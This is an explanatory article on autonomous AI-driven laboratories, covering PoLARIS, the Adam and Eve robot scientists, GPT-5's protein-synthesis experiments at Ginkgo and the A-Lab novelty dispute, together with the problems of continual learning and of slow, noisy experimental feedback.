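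PoLARIS, a laboratory at North Carolina State University, uses a closed loop to make nanoplatelets, which are light-emitting crystals billionths of a metre thick. NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* explains that the researchers chose the starting materials and asked for the brightest lead-free platelets. The system then varied the amounts, temperature and reaction time. It tested each recipe in a tiny flowing droplet, which instruments analysed, and the software used the results to adjust the next recipe.

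PoLARIS chose from billions of possible recipes, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, and learned from the results. NC State calls the resulting platelets the best in their class but does not say in its announcement how much brighter they were. Milad Abolhasani, who led the work, says the system also built a map of how composition and temperature affect the product, which helped the researchers explain why the best recipe worked.

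### Testing hypotheses about yeast

Other laboratories test hypotheses instead of looking for a better recipe. An early example is the robot Adam, described in *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009). Biologists had evidence that yeast contained certain enzymes but did not know which genes encoded them. Adam proposed candidate genes, devised and ran experiments to test them, and interpreted the results. According to Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords*, it confirmed 12 of the 20 hypotheses it tested about 13 enzymes. The researchers then checked its conclusions with their own experiments.

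People gave Adam a freezer full of yeast strains and a database of yeast genes and enzymes. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its biologists helped build Adam's logical model of yeast metabolism, designed the basic format of the experiments, and later worked out why human scientists had missed these genes. Adam learned from physical experiments well before large language models existed.

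Ross King, who led that project, has since added language models to the method with colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, reports that they used an updated version of Eve, his second robot scientist. The work is the subject of *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, in which Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) describe the following process:

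1. A program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for logical patterns, such as a group of strains that resist lithium poorly.
2. A statistical model linked these patterns to amino acid levels that other researchers had measured in 4,678 strains, each missing one gene. This produced 1,933 candidate hypotheses about 16 amino acids.
3. The system selected the hypotheses with the strongest links, and language models designed experiments to test them.
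4. Robots grew yeast under a chemical stress, with and without the substance in question, and a mass spectrometer measured the contents of the cells.
5. Software analysed the results and stored them in a database.

Brunnsåker and colleagues assessed only nine of the hypotheses. Each predicted that an added substance would make the yeast more or less resistant to a stress. The system also added a different amino acid as a control, to check that the effect was specific.

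| Substance and stress | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance | Specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine, caffeine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate, spermine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Aminoadipate, formic acid | Higher | Higher | Yes |
| Lysine, concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| Glutamate, formic acid | Lower | Higher | No |
| Glutamine, acetic acid | Higher | Lower | No |
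| Arginine, lithium | Higher | Little change | No |
| Proline, lactic acid | Higher | Little change | No |
| Proline, formic acid | Lower | Little change | No |

Three of the nine predictions were correct and specific. The caffeine result is the clearest. Arginine alone reduced growth by 2.5% for each millimole per litre, but with caffeine it caused a 19% reduction beyond their separate effects. The spermine prediction may have been correct for a different reason from the one proposed, because the added glutamate did not build up inside the cells.

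The aminoadipate hypothesis came from the system's own measurements. In the earlier formic acid experiment, glutamate had the opposite of its predicted effect, and the control amino acid, alanine, almost cancelled the effect of the formic acid. A statistical model then ranked the substances inside the stressed cells by how well they predicted growth. The system tested aminoadipate, the highest-ranked substance the laboratory had in stock, and found that it partly protected the yeast.

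Brunnsåker and colleagues know of no earlier demonstration of this effect, so the system could hardly have copied it from the literature. But the evidence is modest. The result passed a statistical test that gives a false positive about one time in 20 when there is no effect, and both substances are highly toxic on their own. When one has already stopped most growth, the other has little left to reduce, which can make it look protective.

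The researchers set the scope of the study, prepared the stock solutions and reviewed the experiments for safety. They also moved some sample plates by hand and carried files between unconnected computers. They say that ordinary rule-based programs could have replaced the language models in some steps, so the study does not show that language models were essential to the learning.

In other projects, language models generate the hypotheses and people test them. Clinical Laboratory International describes a commentary by Elemento on two such systems, Robin and Co-Scientist. Elemento points out that their successful hypotheses largely recombined facts already in the literature. The aminoadipate hypothesis differs because it depended on a new measurement, although it has the same form as the hypotheses people designed the system to produce.

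### GPT-5 and protein synthesis

A language model designed the experiments directly in a much larger project. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. The task was to make a fluorescent test protein as cheaply as possible by cell-free synthesis, which uses an extract of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells.

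GPT-5 chose the reagents and their amounts. A checking program rejected designs that the laboratory could not carry out, and robots tested the rest on plastic plates, each with 78 recipes in four copies. The laboratory then reported how much protein each reaction produced, and GPT-5 wrote notebook entries with its analysis and ideas for the next round. The experiment ran for six rounds in six months.

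| Round | Recipes tested | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no experimental results |
| 1 | 1,656 | It received the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 3,586 | It could use some of the extra reagents it had suggested |
| 3 | 3,211 | It gained internet access, analysis software, fuller records and a rival group's paper, and staff improved the DNA and extract |
| 4 | 4,244 | It continued in a similar way |
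| 5 | 7,809 | The researchers selected designs using criteria written by experts |

The lowest cost per gram fell in every round. The best recipe produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre at $422 per gram, compared with 2.39 grams per litre at $698 per gram for the rival group's. OpenAI announced the result in February 2026, and *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) presents it as an example of models learning from laboratory results and deciding what to do next.

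People were responsible for much of the saving, which the headline figure doesn't show. The rival recipe cost $1,676 per litre, and more than 90% of that paid for the extract and DNA. At $422 per gram and 3.04 grams per litre, the new recipe cost about $1,283 per litre. Most of the difference came from using less extract and DNA, and Ginkgo's staff set those amounts for every reaction when they wrote the robots' instructions. Using less of these two ingredients accounts for roughly 40–50% of the saving per gram. The rest came mainly from the higher yield, to which GPT-5's recipes and the staff's improved materials probably both contributed.

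The jump in performance in round 3 is especially hard to interpret because so much changed at once. A better test would have been to give one copy of GPT-5 the same tools and materials but no results from earlier rounds. The improvement from round 0 to round 1 is clearer evidence of learning, since GPT-5 found cheaper recipes with similar yields before it had the extra reagents or the rival paper. It had also suggested several of the rival recipe's key ingredients, including ribose, before it saw that paper.

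The staff also fixed problems. GPT-5's early notebook entries recorded variation above 40% in the yields of identical reactions. The staff changed several reagent solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, which brought the typical variation down to 17%. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 had converted units incorrectly, and every reaction contained only glucose and ribose.

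GPT-5's explanations are less well supported than its recipes. In round 5, reactions with the chemical spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 without it. GPT-5 concluded that spermidine helps to stabilise the cell's protein-making machinery. But the two groups of recipes also differed in other ingredients, which could have caused the difference in yield, as in a passive observation. A direct test would change only the spermidine. Smith and colleagues call such explanations plausible but say they need further experiments.

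The best recipes may also be specific to the test protein. When Smith and colleagues used one of them to make 12 other proteins, only six reached levels visible in a standard laboratory test.

### The A-Lab dispute

Misinterpreting a measurement can make a system appear to have discovered something it has not. The best-known case is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which mixes and heats powders to make inorganic materials. Its 2023 paper, first published as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

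The A-Lab identified its products by their X-ray scattering patterns. In an ordered crystal containing two metals, each metal has its own positions, while in a disordered crystal the two share positions at random. Both crystals can produce nearly the same pattern. The lab took its targets from a database of calculated structures that represents every compound as ordered, so a target could look new even if chemists had already made its disordered version.

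In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that this had probably happened with two thirds of the claimed successes. The A-Lab's researchers reanalysed the patterns by hand and published an *Author Correction*. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, upheld 36 of the other 40 successes and judged four inconclusive. They also said that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so the reanalysis supports most of the identifications but not the original impression that the materials were new.

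What the A-Lab learned is a separate question from whether its products were new. In the corrected paper, now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) report that 30 of the 36 successes used recipes from programs trained on published syntheses. Those successes are evidence of generalising from the literature. When such recipes failed, the system used its own results to design others. The new recipes improved the yield for nine targets, including six for which every earlier recipe had produced none of the target material.

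For one target, a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen, the early recipes formed two stable intermediate products that had little tendency to react further. The A-Lab then chose ingredients that formed a different intermediate, and the yield rose by about 70%. It chose them using both its own experimental results and reaction energies calculated from physical theory.

People selected the targets, wrote the rules for choosing recipes and extended the results by hand. They obtained two more targets by regrinding some failed samples and heating them to higher temperatures. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the laboratory now alerts graduate students at night when a rack jams or a sample spills, and that they try to fix the fault remotely.

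An incorrect identification can also affect what the system does next. The A-Lab stops looking for better recipes once its software identifies more than half of the product as the target. If the software has misidentified another material as the target, the search ends with the wrong answer. An independent measurement, or a person who knows which materials have similar patterns, can catch an error that repeating the same test would only confirm.

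### Where a system keeps what it has learned

These laboratories mostly store results outside a language model. PoLARIS uses its results to build a map of its recipes. The A-Lab recorded 88 reactions between pairs of materials. If a new recipe would produce intermediates already observed there, the A-Lab can predict the remaining reactions and skip the test. This reduced the number of recipes worth trying by up to 80% for some targets. The Chalmers system also avoided an experiment by reusing earlier results. It could check the last hypothesis in its list against existing data because it had already used proline as a control with formic acid.

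A database preserves results exactly, and people can inspect or correct each entry. But it is useful only for questions its format allows. The A-Lab's list of reactions does not help with growing yeast, whereas a language model might connect two fields.

A language model can use stored results by reading them into its context. *AI for Biologists* (2026) explains that an agent system coordinates a language model, a user and various tools, and is not a model itself. The system can therefore improve while the language model's weights remain the same. In the protein project, GPT-5 received its results as files and could analyse them with software.

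The size of the context limits this method. If each recipe and its result took 100 tokens, the project's 28,000-plus recipes would take more than 2.8 million tokens, well above the limit of about a million that Lee gives for leading models. GPT-5 would have to work from summaries or use a program to search the full data. Lee's concern about lost hunches is most relevant here.

### Updating the weights

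A developer could avoid this limit by training the model on the results. Doing this repeatedly without losing earlier abilities is called continual learning. It is difficult because the same weights contribute to many abilities, so training on new results can make the model lose old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A model with only two weights shows the problem. Let its prediction be

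y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

with both weights equal to 1. For the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, it correctly predicts 2. A new experiment then shows that the inputs 1 and 0 should give 3. Training on this result alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ played no part in the error. The model now gets the new case right but predicts 4 for the old one.

The weights 3 and −1 would give the right answer in both cases, and training finds them if the developer mixes the old example with the new one. Forgetting in this example therefore results from the training procedure, not from a lack of room in the model, which supports Sutton's view that the problem is curable. But a large language model has billions of weights and so many abilities that nobody can include an example of every ability in each update.

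Developers can partly protect a model's earlier abilities by replaying a sample of old training data, penalising changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, or keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. Replay requires access to suitable old data. A strong penalty makes it harder for the model to learn anything new. Training additional weights leaves the original ones intact, but if each subject has its own set, a discovery in one subject does not automatically help with another.

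Training on laboratory data also carries the risk of learning from faulty measurements. If GPT-5 had trained on the early protein results, it might have learned the robots' dispensing errors along with the chemistry. A researcher can delete a faulty measurement from a database in seconds, but removing its influence from a network may require retraining. Checking and repeating results before training on them is safer, although it delays the learning.

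Some developers have begun to train language models on laboratory outcomes. In *Building the agent driven era of science with NVIDIA BioNeMo Agent Toolkit*, Lila says it further trains reasoning models, including Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3, on data from its automated laboratories. The company hopes that a single model will apply insights from chemistry to biology, or from materials to medicine. To show that the laboratory data caused any such transfer, Lila would need to compare the model with a copy trained the same way but without those data, and test both on experiments from a field that neither was trained on.

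Smith and colleagues say that their laboratory, which generated almost 150,000 data points, can produce enough data for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues used only 6,000 outcomes to improve GPT-4.1's forecasts of AI experiments. However, most of the protein data concern variations on one reaction and may teach a model little about anything else. Both this plan for reinforcement learning and Lila's training involve collecting a batch of results and then updating a model, rather than learning continuously as Silver and Sutton want.

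### Slow, costly and noisy feedback

Even a perfect method for updating weights would need informative results. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) contrast mathematics, where a computer can check candidate solutions easily and often immediately, with biomedical research, where each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. They say the evidence that AI systems can complete the whole loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is often anecdotal.

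Slow experiments limit how often a system can change its approach. A reaction in the protein project usually took 20 hours. Running more than 28,000 of them one after another would have taken about 64 years, so the laboratory ran hundreds at a time. This produced plenty of data, but GPT-5 could revise its general strategy only five times, between the six main rounds. AlphaProof, by contrast, could change its approach after every step of a proof.

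Noise makes each result less informative. The number of repetitions needed to detect a given difference grows with the square of the variation between identical tests. When Ginkgo's staff reduced that variation from about 40% to 17%, they cut the repetitions needed by a factor of more than five. Better liquid dispensing may therefore have helped GPT-5 as much as a better method of choosing recipes would have.

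A physical test may also fail to show which part of an idea was wrong. When glutamate did not have the predicted effect on yeast under formic acid stress, the hypothesis about the biology might have been wrong, or the glutamate might not have built up in the cells. The Chalmers system could investigate because it measured the cells' contents as well as their growth. A proof checker such as Lean avoids this problem, and a laboratory can reduce it by taking several kinds of measurement, though each one adds to the cost.

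Some physical experiments are much faster. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a Yale project in which Claude controls laser pulses aimed at a rubidium atom and collects the data. It can collect as much data in one night as a person would in a week. The experiment suits an AI system because machines control every input and output. Such work will probably remain limited to similarly constrained settings for now.

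For biomedical research, Fang, Zitnik and colleagues propose that scientists choose which experiments to pursue, while AI systems continually compare hypotheses with the accumulating results and record which result belongs to which hypothesis. Such a record would let a system learn from a result that arrives months after the hypothesis it was meant to test.
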